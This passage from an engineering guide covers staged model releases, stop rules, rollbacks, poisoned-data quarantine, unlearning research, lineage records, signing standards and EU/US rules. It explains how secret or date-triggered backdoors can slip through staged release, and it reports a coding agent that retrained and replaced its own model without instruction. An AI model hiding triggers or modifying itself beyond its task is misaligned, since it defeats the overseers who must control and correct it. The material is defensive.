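These waiting times hold only if the company recognises every case. If its monitors catch only half, the times double. Showing that a harm has become more common also takes much longer than seeing it once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case in 10,000 to two, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company would need about 185,000 conversations with each model, which would take 13 days at 10%.

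Very frequent updates leave no time for this. If an assistant with the same traffic changed every five hours, as Cursor's can, each version would handle only about 30,000 conversations, even at full release. The company would replace each version just as a harm of this kind became likely to appear.

The company should assign customers to the candidate by customer rather than by conversation, so that it can link later complaints to the right version. It also needs an equal group of customers on the incumbent at the same time, since complaints may rise on Mondays or after a courier strike whichever model is running. With fixed groups, the same person can get bad answers repeatedly, so every customer in the trial needs an easy way to reach a human.

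### Stop rules

A stop rule specifies in advance what result will halt the release and what happens next. Without one, staff under pressure to finish can explain away each bad sign. The company might write these:

| Signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A reply reveals another customer's address | One confirmed case | Return to the incumbent |
| Complaints | Significantly more than in the incumbent's group | Return to the incumbent |
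| Handovers to staff | One-fifth above the incumbent's group | Pause and investigate |
| A fault that a tester predicted | Staff see the named warning sign | Pause and investigate |
| Monitoring data | Missing for an hour | Do not widen |

The complaint limit has to allow for chance. Suppose 3% of conversations with the incumbent lead to a complaint, and the company compares the groups once at the end of each of the three stages. To keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%, it can set the false-alarm rate for each comparison at 1.67%. The candidate would then fail the 1% stage if its complaint rate were at least 1.4 percentage points higher than the incumbent's, and the 10% stage if it were at least 0.3 points higher. If the candidate's true complaint rate were 3.5%, the 10% stage would detect the increase about 91% of the time.

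With this rule, the company would stop at most two or three good updates a year. Checking the complaint rate every hour with an ordinary 5% test would stop far more, because four days of hourly checks give 96 chances for a false alarm.

A rule that triggers a rollback after a single case works only if the incumbent almost never has the same fault. If the incumbent reveals an address once in 50,000 conversations, a candidate with the same rate has an 87% chance of revealing one before it reaches all users. The company should know the incumbent's rate before it writes the rule. Rolling back wouldn't remove the fault, so the company would also have to fix it in the incumbent.

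Someone on duty must have authority to act on these rules at night and at weekends. OpenAI, for example, recognised the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday.

### Faults that staged release can miss

A backdoor with a secret trigger can pass every stage, because an attacker who knows the release is staged can wait until it is complete to use the trigger. More traffic won't reveal the backdoor if none of it contains the trigger. The trigger can also be a date, like the one that activated the credential-stealing backdoor described earlier.

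Even an impatient attacker might escape notice. If a secret refund phrase appears in 20 of the week's 1,000,000 conversations, the candidate's first 30,000 conversations will contain it 0.6 times on average, with a 55% chance that none contain it. If it does appear, staff see one unusual refund among thousands. A clean staged release is therefore almost no evidence that an update is free of backdoors, so the company should keep the ability to roll back months later.

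Some ordinary harms also appear too late for the staged release to catch. The company's best measure of whether the assistant solved a problem is whether the customer comes back within seven days, but the new model reaches everyone after four days. The company should keep about 5% of customers on the old model for another week or two, then compare the two groups.

### When quality falls but the weights haven't changed

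If answers get worse during or after a release, the new weights may not be the cause. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of its answers, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system shared out work sent more requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.
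- **Server settings.** From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, so an English question could get an answer with Thai characters in it. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Token selection.** In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. It could make the most probable token disappear from consideration.

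The routing fault affected some people repeatedly, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic releases changes to small "canary" groups first, but this did not prevent the faults. Its evaluations also did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

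A rollback is often justified before anyone understands the cause of a fault. Anthropic rolled back the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. Waiting for proof would have left users exposed.

The support company can narrow down the cause by sending the same held-out prompts through the live service and through a separate, known-good server with the same adapter. If only the live service does badly, the fault probably lies in how it runs the model. The comparison groups also help, because a fault in the shared servers would usually lower quality for both the candidate and the incumbent. After its own failures, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

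### What a rollback has to restore

A model's behaviour depends on everything the company deployed with it, so restoring the old weights alone may not restore the old behaviour.

| Part | What can go wrong if the company leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Adapter | The faulty behaviour continues |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the candidate make the incumbent worse |
| Decoding settings | A temperature or reasoning limit chosen for the candidate doesn't suit the incumbent |
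| Tool definitions | The incumbent calls the refund tool in a format it no longer accepts |
| Safety filters | Filters tuned to the candidate's wording miss the incumbent's faults |
| User memory | Notes written by the faulty version keep influencing replies |

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) shows how much these other parts matter. Three changes made Claude Code worse, while people who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected:

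- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make replies faster. Users disliked the loss of quality, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, an attempt to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions cleared it on every later turn instead. The model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in its final answer. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

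Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. For changes that might reduce quality, it will use gradual rollouts with soak periods, which hold a change at a fixed share of users for a while before expanding it. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. The support company's staff should likewise use the same version as customers, because an internal version can hide faults that customers see.

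The company should save each release as one numbered package containing all these parts, and restore the whole package unless it has a reason to keep a newer part. For example, it should keep the current policy documents, because the returns policy hasn't changed back. Restoring last week's copy of user memory would erase a customer's new address along with the faulty version's notes. The company should therefore label each note with a date and model version so it can delete only the bad ones.

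#### Changing an adapter or a full model

An adapter is much faster to replace than a full model. At 10 gigabits a second, copying the 35-megabyte adapter from the GPT-3 example takes 0.03 seconds, while copying the 350-gigabyte model takes nearly five minutes, not counting the time to load it and move users to it. With a full model, the company also has to replace servers in groups so that the rest can handle the traffic, which is why OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

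Rollback speed matters most after full release. If a fault affects 1% of the support company's conversations, it reaches about 60 customers an hour. Moving customers back steadily over 24 hours would expose about 700 more to the fault, compared with about ten for a switch that takes ten minutes.

Detaching the adapter is faster still, but it puts customers back on the base model, which wasn't trained on the new returns policy. The company will usually want to restore the previous adapter with the exact base model it was trained on. If it has merged adapters into the base weights, it should reload a saved copy of the earlier weights, because subtracting an adapter can leave small rounding errors. If the base model contains a backdoor, changing the adapter won't remove it.

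A rollback does not undo what the assistant has already done. The company still has to contact customers who got wrong advice and correct mistaken refunds. In conversations still in progress, the restored version will read the faulty version's earlier replies and may continue in the same way, so it is safer to restart those conversations or pass them to staff.

### Why restoring the weights does not undo an update

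Suppose the company starts releasing version 31 on a Monday and, following the four-day schedule, gives it to everyone from Friday. By Sunday night, it has handled 530,000 of the week's 1,000,000 conversations. If the company picks its next training batch at random from the rated conversations, about 10,600 of the 20,000 examples contain version 31's replies. The following Wednesday, staff discover that version 31 has been falsely telling customers that their refunds have gone through. They restore version 30 within minutes, but version 32 has already trained on the 10,600 examples. Many of these may have good ratings because the customers believed the assistant.

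OpenAI's goblin habit persisted in a similar way, reaching a model that had started training before anyone found the cause. The company has to stop the data as well as the model:

1. **Freeze data collection.** The company stops adding conversations to batches and halts any training run or release that may have used the bad data. It keeps logging conversations, because investigators will need them.
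2. **Quarantine by version and date.** It sets aside everything version 31 wrote since shadow running began, together with the ratings, memory notes and corrected answers based on it. The batch that produced version 31 goes into quarantine as well, since it may contain the cause.
3. **Find descendants.** It lists every model that started from version 31's weights or trained on the quarantined data, using the lineage records. The list should include reward models, judges and filters.
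4. **Retrain.** It builds a replacement from a version that predates the problem, without the quarantined data. The new candidate goes through every test and stage again, and the fault becomes a permanent regression case.

Removing only the conversations with visible faults is less safe. Replies from version 31 that look harmless might still pass its traits to a model trained on them, through the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues described. Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that content filtering alone doesn't reliably prevent this.

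Diluting bad conversations with clean ones isn't a safe fix, since clean data made some backdoors work in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify where an example came from, though they haven't tested this. The company should therefore store the version number beside each conversation and keep it out of the training text, where it could become a trigger.

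Even with the quarantine, the company has enough data to fill a batch if the filters don't remove too much. Excluding the test group, about 22,300 of the week's rated conversations came from version 30. The company may also be able to reuse customers' questions from the bad period by having a trusted version write new replies, once it has ruled out the customers' messages as the source of the poison.

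### Retraining, data shards and unlearning

Retraining without the bad data is the most reliable remedy, and it takes little compute for a weekly adapter. If the company always restarts from the base model, it removes the bad examples from the current batch and the replay archive, then trains once on 20,000 examples. If each adapter continues from the last and the poison is eight weeks old, the company has to go back eight versions, and repeating every update would mean training on 160,000 examples.

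Retraining removes only the poison that the company has found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is not the ideal standard when unidentified bad examples remain. If an attacker planted 500 examples and the company finds 400, the remaining 100 could still be enough to change the model's answers. The company therefore has reason to quarantine all data from a suspect version, supplier or date, even if that means losing good examples.

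A company can prepare to remove training examples by dividing its data into shards, training a separate adapter on each and averaging their predictions. To remove an example, it retrains only the adapter that used it. With ten equal shards, that means retraining on about 2,000 examples instead of 20,000. However, each adapter learns from less data, and running all ten for every reply takes a lot of computation. Assigning examples to shards at random can also spread poisoned data, since ten bad examples would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average. Dividing the data by supplier or date would usually confine bad examples to fewer shards.

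*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) calls full retraining and exact removal methods "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. That applies far more to models trained on web-scale data than to the support company's adapters.

#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, using much less computing than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method could undo every kind of poison they tried or consistently match retraining.

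The results depended on the type of damage. In one test, poison had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But this typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training step by making the bad examples less likely, left the damaged classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

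Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, supported by experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more clean training can't easily push the weights back. A common privacy test for whether a model was trained on a given example also made several methods look successful when they weren't, so the company would have to test for the poisoned behaviour itself.

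These were small models, and newer results are mixed:

- *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used gradient ascent on models that summarise text, with steps a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning. Every ten steps, it checked the summaries and went back to the previous saved version if their score had fallen below 95% of the original. Removing about 1,000 detected examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU and hardly lowered summary quality. The method assumes that poisoned examples differ enough from clean ones for the change to leave ordinary behaviour alone.
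- *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", still concludes that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poison. It relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't separate evidence.
- *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) found that unlearning clean examples can make a planted backdoor stronger, so even an ordinary deletion request is a reason to test again.

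Rezaei and colleagues offer a method that depends on keeping old versions. They take a checkpoint, meaning a copy of the weights saved before the model saw the bad data, and train it on the bad data alone. The resulting change estimates what that data did, and they subtract it from the current model:

new weights = current weights − α × (checkpoint after training on bad data − checkpoint)

For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in the checkpoint, 0.60 after training on the bad data, and 0.80 in the current model. With α = 1, the corrected weight is 0.70. An optional second term adds back a change learned from data the developer wants to keep. The method often did better than earlier ones on three benchmarks, including one where models had to recover facts overwritten by false documents. It worked best with a checkpoint saved shortly before training on the bad data, though much older ones could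 still help. The benchmarks cover facts and text the model should forget, but not hidden triggers.

The support company has little reason to use any of these methods, because retraining an adapter costs so little. Unlearning makes more sense for a developer that would need weeks to retrain a full model. Even then, it is safer to serve an older version in the meantime and treat the unlearned model as a new candidate.

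### The costs of going back

A rollback also removes whatever the update improved. If version 31 corrected wrong advice that 5,000 customers a week had been getting, restoring version 30 brings the wrong advice back. The company should compare that harm with the harm from the fault it wants to stop, and patch the old version where it can, for example by adding the correct policy to its system prompt.

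Removing an old workaround can also expose a fault that nobody knew it was hiding. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, and this exposed a deeper fault. Restoring a package that lacks a recent workaround could do the same.

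Some customers may prefer the withdrawn version. People in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o, and customers might like a friendlier support assistant even if it gives false assurances. Letting them keep the faulty version would leave them exposed to those assurances. The company should tell customers what it is withdrawing and why, and it could later restore the friendlier tone without the false assurances.

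Security fixes are the most dangerous thing to lose in a rollback, because attackers may already know how to exploit the older version. NIST, the US government's standards institute, argued in a June 2026 announcement that developers can't secure an AI system once and leave it. It recommended constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating systems against the ones found, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

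The announcement relies on a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". If a checker could verify such a statement for some forbidden prompt, a short program could search through prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, then output it. For a large enough n, this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify any such statement when n is that large, even though many are true.

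Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any finite set of guardrails. But the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of a program, and it would take a further argument to show that the checker also can't verify whether a prompt breaks a rule. A filter that refused every prompt would stop every attack, though it would also make the assistant useless. The proof doesn't show how many successful attacks exist, how hard they are to find, or how to find them. Vassilev writes only that updating guardrails against newly found attacks "may be effective". The proof doesn't cover poisoned updates or rollback.

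The advice to keep testing and updating is sound even without the proof, because testers do find new attacks after release. To be ready for a rollback, the company has to keep the old version's defences current. It should save every successful attack as a test and run all of these tests on the previous release each week. If an attack works only on the older version, the company can add a new filter to that version before any rollback.

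## Recording the lineage of adapters and updates

The support company can find a bad release's descendants only if it has kept records all along. An adapter is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the file which conversations it was trained on.

### What to record

The company should write a record for every candidate, including the ones it rejects. Without the rejected ones, nobody can later tell whether a candidate passed the gate on the first attempt or was the tenth one tried. The record for adapter 4, which the company trained in March, might look like this:

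| Field | Entry for adapter 4 | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight parent | Base model 2; no earlier adapter | Find models built on faulty weights |
| Hashes (shortened) | Base 3fa1…c27e; adapter 91d0…4b8a; no merged copy | Check which files are running |
| New data | Batch 8: 18,000 conversations from 2–8 March; adapter 2 wrote 17,400 of the replies and staff wrote 600 | Find models that learned from a faulty source |
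| Replayed data | 400 conversations from batch 7; 1,600 from batches 1 to 6 | Find old examples that came back |
| Filters, reward and judges | Screening rules 12; filter judge 4 with rubric 5; gate judge 2; no reward model | Find batches and results that a faulty judge affected |
| Code and settings | Code version 7c2e91f; rank 16; learning rate 0.0001; seed 4127 | Repeat the training run |
| Test results | 2 fewer correct answers than adapter 3 out of 920 (limit 6); 4 fewer than the reference model out of 1,500 (limit 9); no backdoor found | See what the tests covered |
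| Approvals | Data lead, 9 March; release lead, 13 March; one tester's warning about tone, closed 12 March | Ask the right person |
| Serving configuration | System prompt 41; temperature 0.3; refund tool 6; safety filter 9 | Restore the whole package |
| Status | In release from 16 March | Stop a withdrawn version from loading |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so staff can check that the adapter on a server is the one that passed the tests. If the company merges an adapter into the base model, the merged file needs its own hash because its contents differ from both original files.

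The two data rows summarise a manifest with one line for each of the 20,000 conversations. Each line records the conversation's ID, date and source, the feedback signal that selected it, the customer's consent, and the model or person that wrote the reply. The last field is easy to leave out, but staff need it to trace subliminal learning.

The seed and settings let staff repeat a training run, but they may not get exactly the same weights. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. The company should therefore keep the adapter itself too. At 35 megabytes each, a year's 52 adapters take 1.8 gigabytes, and the 1,040,000 training conversations take about 5.2 gigabytes if each is 5 kilobytes. That is too little data for storage costs to matter, but privacy may be a reason to keep less.

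### Tracing a poisoned batch

Suppose staff discover in April that someone poisoned batch 7. The company numbers its batches and adapters separately, since some batches never lead to an adapter. It trained three adapters at around that time, all starting from the same base model:

| Adapter | New data | Who wrote the replies | Replayed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Batch 7 | Adapter 2 | Batches 1 to 6 |
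| 4 | Batch 8 | Adapter 2 and staff | Batches 1 to 6, plus 400 conversations from batch 7 |
| 5 | Batch 9 | Adapters 2 and 3 | Batches 1 to 6 |

Adapter 2 was still serving customers when the company collected batch 8, because adapter 3 was in testing. The next week adapter 3 handled 53% of conversations during its staged release, so it generated about 9,500 of the 18,000 new replies in batch 9.

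If the company had recorded only the weights each adapter started from, staff would know that it collected batch 7 to train adapter 3. They would withdraw that adapter and look for others built on its weights. They would find none, because adapters 4 and 5 both started from the base, so they would stop searching and adapter 5 might keep serving customers.

With the full records, staff can draw an arrow from each item to whatever the company made from it, treating a model's replies as an item too:

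- batch 7 → adapter 3 → adapter 3's replies → batch 9 → adapter 5
- batch 7 → 400 replayed conversations → adapter 4

They mark batch 7 and everything its arrows lead to, then follow the arrows from each newly marked item until they find nothing new. This search finds all three adapters. It would also find a judge trained on batch 7 and any later batch that the judge filtered.

A marked adapter has been exposed to the poison but may not be harmful. If 0.5% of the new conversations in batch 7 were poisoned, the 400 that adapter 4 replayed would include two poisoned ones on average, with a 13% chance of including none. Once staff know which conversations were poisoned, they can check adapter 4's manifest to see whether it replayed any of them.

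A more serious problem is that the search soon marks every new batch and adapter. Each week's batch contains replies from recent adapters, so every adapter after the fifth also descends from batch 7. The company should therefore record how much data each arrow represents, such as 400 conversations or 9,500 replies, and investigate the largest exposures first. It should restore adapter 2, the newest version the search leaves unmarked, while it quarantines the data and retrains.

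Staff can also search backwards from a fault. Suppose adapters 4 and 5 both produce messages to customers about refunds that never happened, and adapter 2, which learned from batches 1 to 6, doesn't. The two faulty adapters share the base model, adapter 2 and batches 1 to 7. Excluding adapter 2 and everything it came from leaves batch 7. That makes batch 7 a strong lead but doesn't prove it caused the fault. Clarke and colleagues found that some poison has no effect until the model also trains on suitable clean data, so the poison could be in an earlier batch, such as batch 3.

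Both searches miss any link that nobody recorded. For example, if a contractor pastes in answers from a chatbot, the manifest will list the contractor as the writer. The company should require its suppliers to declare which models they used, and treat undeclared sources as unknown rather than human.

### Merging adapters and moving them to a new base

A company may combine two adapters, for example one trained on refunds and one trained for a friendlier tone:

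W' = W + 0.7·B₁A₁ + 0.3·B₂A₂

The merged model has two adapters as parents and inherits every ancestor of both. If either adapter descends from batch 7, so does the merged model, even when that adapter's share of the merge is only 0.3. Each adapter's test results don't apply to the merged model, which nobody has tested.

The record also has to give the exact merging method, because "averaging" two adapters can mean two different calculations. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 1, A₁ = 2, B₂ = 3 and A₂ = 4. Averaging the two corrections, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, gives (2 + 12)/2, or 7. Averaging the Bs and the As first, then multiplying, gives 2 × 3, or 6. Someone rebuilding the model from a record that lists only "averaging" might end up with a different model. The company should also keep the separate adapters, because it can't reliably recover each one's contribution from the merged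 weights.

Moving an adapter to a new base model is harder to record because developers can do it in three ways. They can attach the old adapter unchanged if the two base models have matrices of the same size, and the result then has the old adapter and the new base as parents. They can train a new adapter on the archived batches, in which case it inherits the old adapter's data but none of its weights. They can also train a new adapter to imitate the old one's answers. This new adapter shares no weights with the old one but still descends from it, as adapter 5 descends from adapter 3.

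A new base model offers some protection against subliminal learning but none against poison that appears openly in the answers. Whichever method the company uses, it should leave the test fields blank until it has repeated the tests, because the correction BA was trained on top of the old weights W and may behave differently with new ones.

### What a signature proves

Anyone who can replace an adapter file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. Signing the hashes makes such a replacement detectable. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a process in which a program hashes each file in a model and lists the hashes with the file names. The company then signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, a server recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create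 them.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* makes the same limited claim, that customers can confirm that NVIDIA published a model and that nobody has tampered with it since.

Red Hat also lists the poisoning of models and datasets among the attacks that signing helps to prevent. Signing does help against changes made afterwards, because if an intruder swaps the approved batch for another, the signature no longer matches. But a customer's poisoned rating gets into the batch before anyone signs it, so the company would have signed adapter 3 in good faith. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the main model-signing standard, asks whether users still need to scan signed models. They do, because a model may have been poisoned before it was signed.

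Adapter 3's signature also stays valid after staff discover the poison. Someone with access to the servers could reinstall the adapter, and it would pass the signature check. The server should check the adapter's current status as well as its signature. The company should also sign the whole release package, since a signature on the adapter alone doesn't detect changes to the system prompt.

### Signing and provenance standards

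Four public standards cover parts of this record, and they do different jobs.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. Its software library reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced the specification that June. OMS works with models of any size or format and, according to OpenSSF, with several kinds of key.

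OMS has the clearest evidence of use. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too. NVIDIA's story also appears in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026). This evidence shows that a large publisher signs its models, but not how many downloaders check the signatures.

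SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of security for the process that produces software. Its build provenance records which system built a file and from which inputs. A company could treat a training run as a build whose inputs are the base model, the batch and the code. SLSA recommends its provenance format but doesn't require it. The current version, 1.2, adds a track for how developers manage source code, which version 1.0 had left out, as SLSA (2025) explained when it released a draft.

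**CycloneDX** is a format for a bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Since version 1.5 it has had a section called formulation for recording how a system "was created, trained, or deployed", according to OWASP, the security foundation behind the format. OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released* describes additions that mostly concern cryptography, intellectual property and distribution. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) is more useful for AI. CycloneDX is also a formal standard, and its second edition is Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

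SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, divides its records into profiles. The AI profile describes a model's type, use and limitations, and the dataset profile describes how the data was collected and prepared. The build profile records settings, start and end times, and the computing environment. SPDX also describes relationships between items, so it can represent a graph like the one used to find adapters 4 and 5. The draft of version 3.1 increases the relationship types from 59 to 76, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026). SPDX (2026) released that draft for testing in January and warned that features might still change. No final version had appeared on SPDX's news page by September. Meanwhile, version 3.0 was going through ISO's approval process as a draft international standard.

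| Standard | What it records | Version | Evidence of use with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Who signed which files | Library 1.0, April 2025 | NVIDIA's catalogue; Kaggle adopting |
| SLSA | How a system built a file | 1.2 | Mainly a software standard |
| CycloneDX | Components and how they were made | 1.7 | AI guide published in March 2026 |
| SPDX | Components and their relationships | 3.1 in draft | AI and dataset profiles available |

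The published guides and profiles for CycloneDX and SPDX show that people can describe a model in these formats, but they aren't evidence that many people do. Governments haven't settled what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) publishes minimum contents for software bills of materials and notes that AI systems may need more.

The support company should start with its own database of records and arrows, and sign every release package with OMS. It can generate a CycloneDX or SPDX file from the database if a business customer asks for one. Recording who wrote each training reply matters more than the choice between those two formats, since neither can include information the company didn't collect. The company should also record which hash and signature methods it used, so that it can sign old packages again if one of those methods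 becomes unsafe.

### Who may write to the registry

The registry is the database that holds these records and determines which version the servers load. An insider with unrestricted write access could delete the recorded link from batch 7 to adapter 4, or mark an untested adapter as approved.

AI agents need the same limits as employees. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent on a routine maintenance task had retrained and replaced the model it ran on, without being told to. So no person or program that can train a model should also be able to deploy it.

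For the support company, this means dividing up the permissions:

- The training program can add an adapter and the record of its run.
- The testing program can add results but can't change the adapter.
- A named person who didn't train the adapter can approve it.
- The servers can read the registry and load approved versions, but can't write to it.
- A coding agent can propose a training run, and a person decides whether to start it.

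A single employee on night duty should be able to restore an earlier approved version, but deploying a new version should require two people. If restoring also required two, the access rules would slow down the rollbacks that the company keeps old versions for.

Nobody should be able to edit an old entry. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. To make secret edits visible, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it:

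hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A person who controls the whole registry could recalculate every later hash, so the company should copy the latest hash each day to a system run by a different administrator.

### Legal duties when a model changes

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An ordinary support assistant would probably fall outside these categories, but it would probably be high-risk if the company used it to rank applicants for support jobs.

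Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

#### Planned changes and substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A later change is a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

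*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned them in the initial assessment, documented them, and kept them within the limits set there. A company that updates weekly would therefore want the assessment to cover its update process: where the data comes from, which tests it runs on each candidate, and how much the scores may change. It could then use the lineage records as evidence that each update stayed within the plan.

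The line between a routine update and a substantial change is less clear. In CERRE's example, a retailer retrains its system for ranking job applicants, using the latest twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The paper, which had input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. The EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

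A planned update can also affect systems that its provider doesn't control. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a ward alarm system uses those scores to set its thresholds. A planned update to the scoring system improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but the alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. The record should therefore list the systems that depend on a model as well as those it came from.

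Article 15 of the Act covers two of the problems in this cycle, feedback loops and data poisoning. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its developer has to do what it can to stop biased answers from feeding into the system's later inputs, and to counter any such loops that remain. Training adapter 5 on adapter 3's replies created a loop of this kind. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. It sets no numerical limit for either problem, so the company would have to justify its own.

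#### The compute test for general-purpose models

Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The company would then have to document only its own changes and new data. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

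If the company can't find out how much computing the original model's training took, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The weekly update is far below both. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a base model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or one 35,000th of the lower threshold. A year of updates would use about 0.15% of that threshold.

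The guidelines use the amount of computing as a sign of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples to unlock harmful answers, which would take almost no computing. Falling below the threshold therefore determines who has to do the paperwork but is no evidence that the update is safe.

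The test doesn't apply to the original developer. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the developer's later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The developer has to keep the existing documentation up to date but doesn't have to produce a new set.

#### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the planned-change rule, but only for medical devices. Congress gave it the power to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, in three parts:

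1. A description of the changes it intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, testing with pass marks, and release.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each, though a change outside the plan may need one. The support company has no such duty, but the format suits it well. Once a year, it could write down which changes its weekly updates may make and which pass marks apply, and send anything else through the full red-team sequence. The plan would also make it harder for staff to relax a pass mark to get that week's update out.

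### Privacy and deletion

Full records can make it easier to respect customers' privacy. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If a customer's conversation was in batch 8 and was replayed in two later batches, the manifests list it in all three. Without them, the company might delete one copy and keep training on the others.

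But the same law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Archiving a million conversations in case one proves to be poisoned is hard to reconcile with that. The AI Act's record-keeping duties don't resolve the conflict, because they require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation about the system and its data for ten years, but not a copy of every conversation.

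The company can reduce the conflict by storing the text separately from the graph. The registry holds a random ID for each conversation, with its date, source type and the version that wrote the reply. The text is kept in another database with stricter access. When a customer asks for erasure, the company deletes the text and marks the ID as deleted. Staff can still trace which adapters used that conversation, but they can no longer read it.

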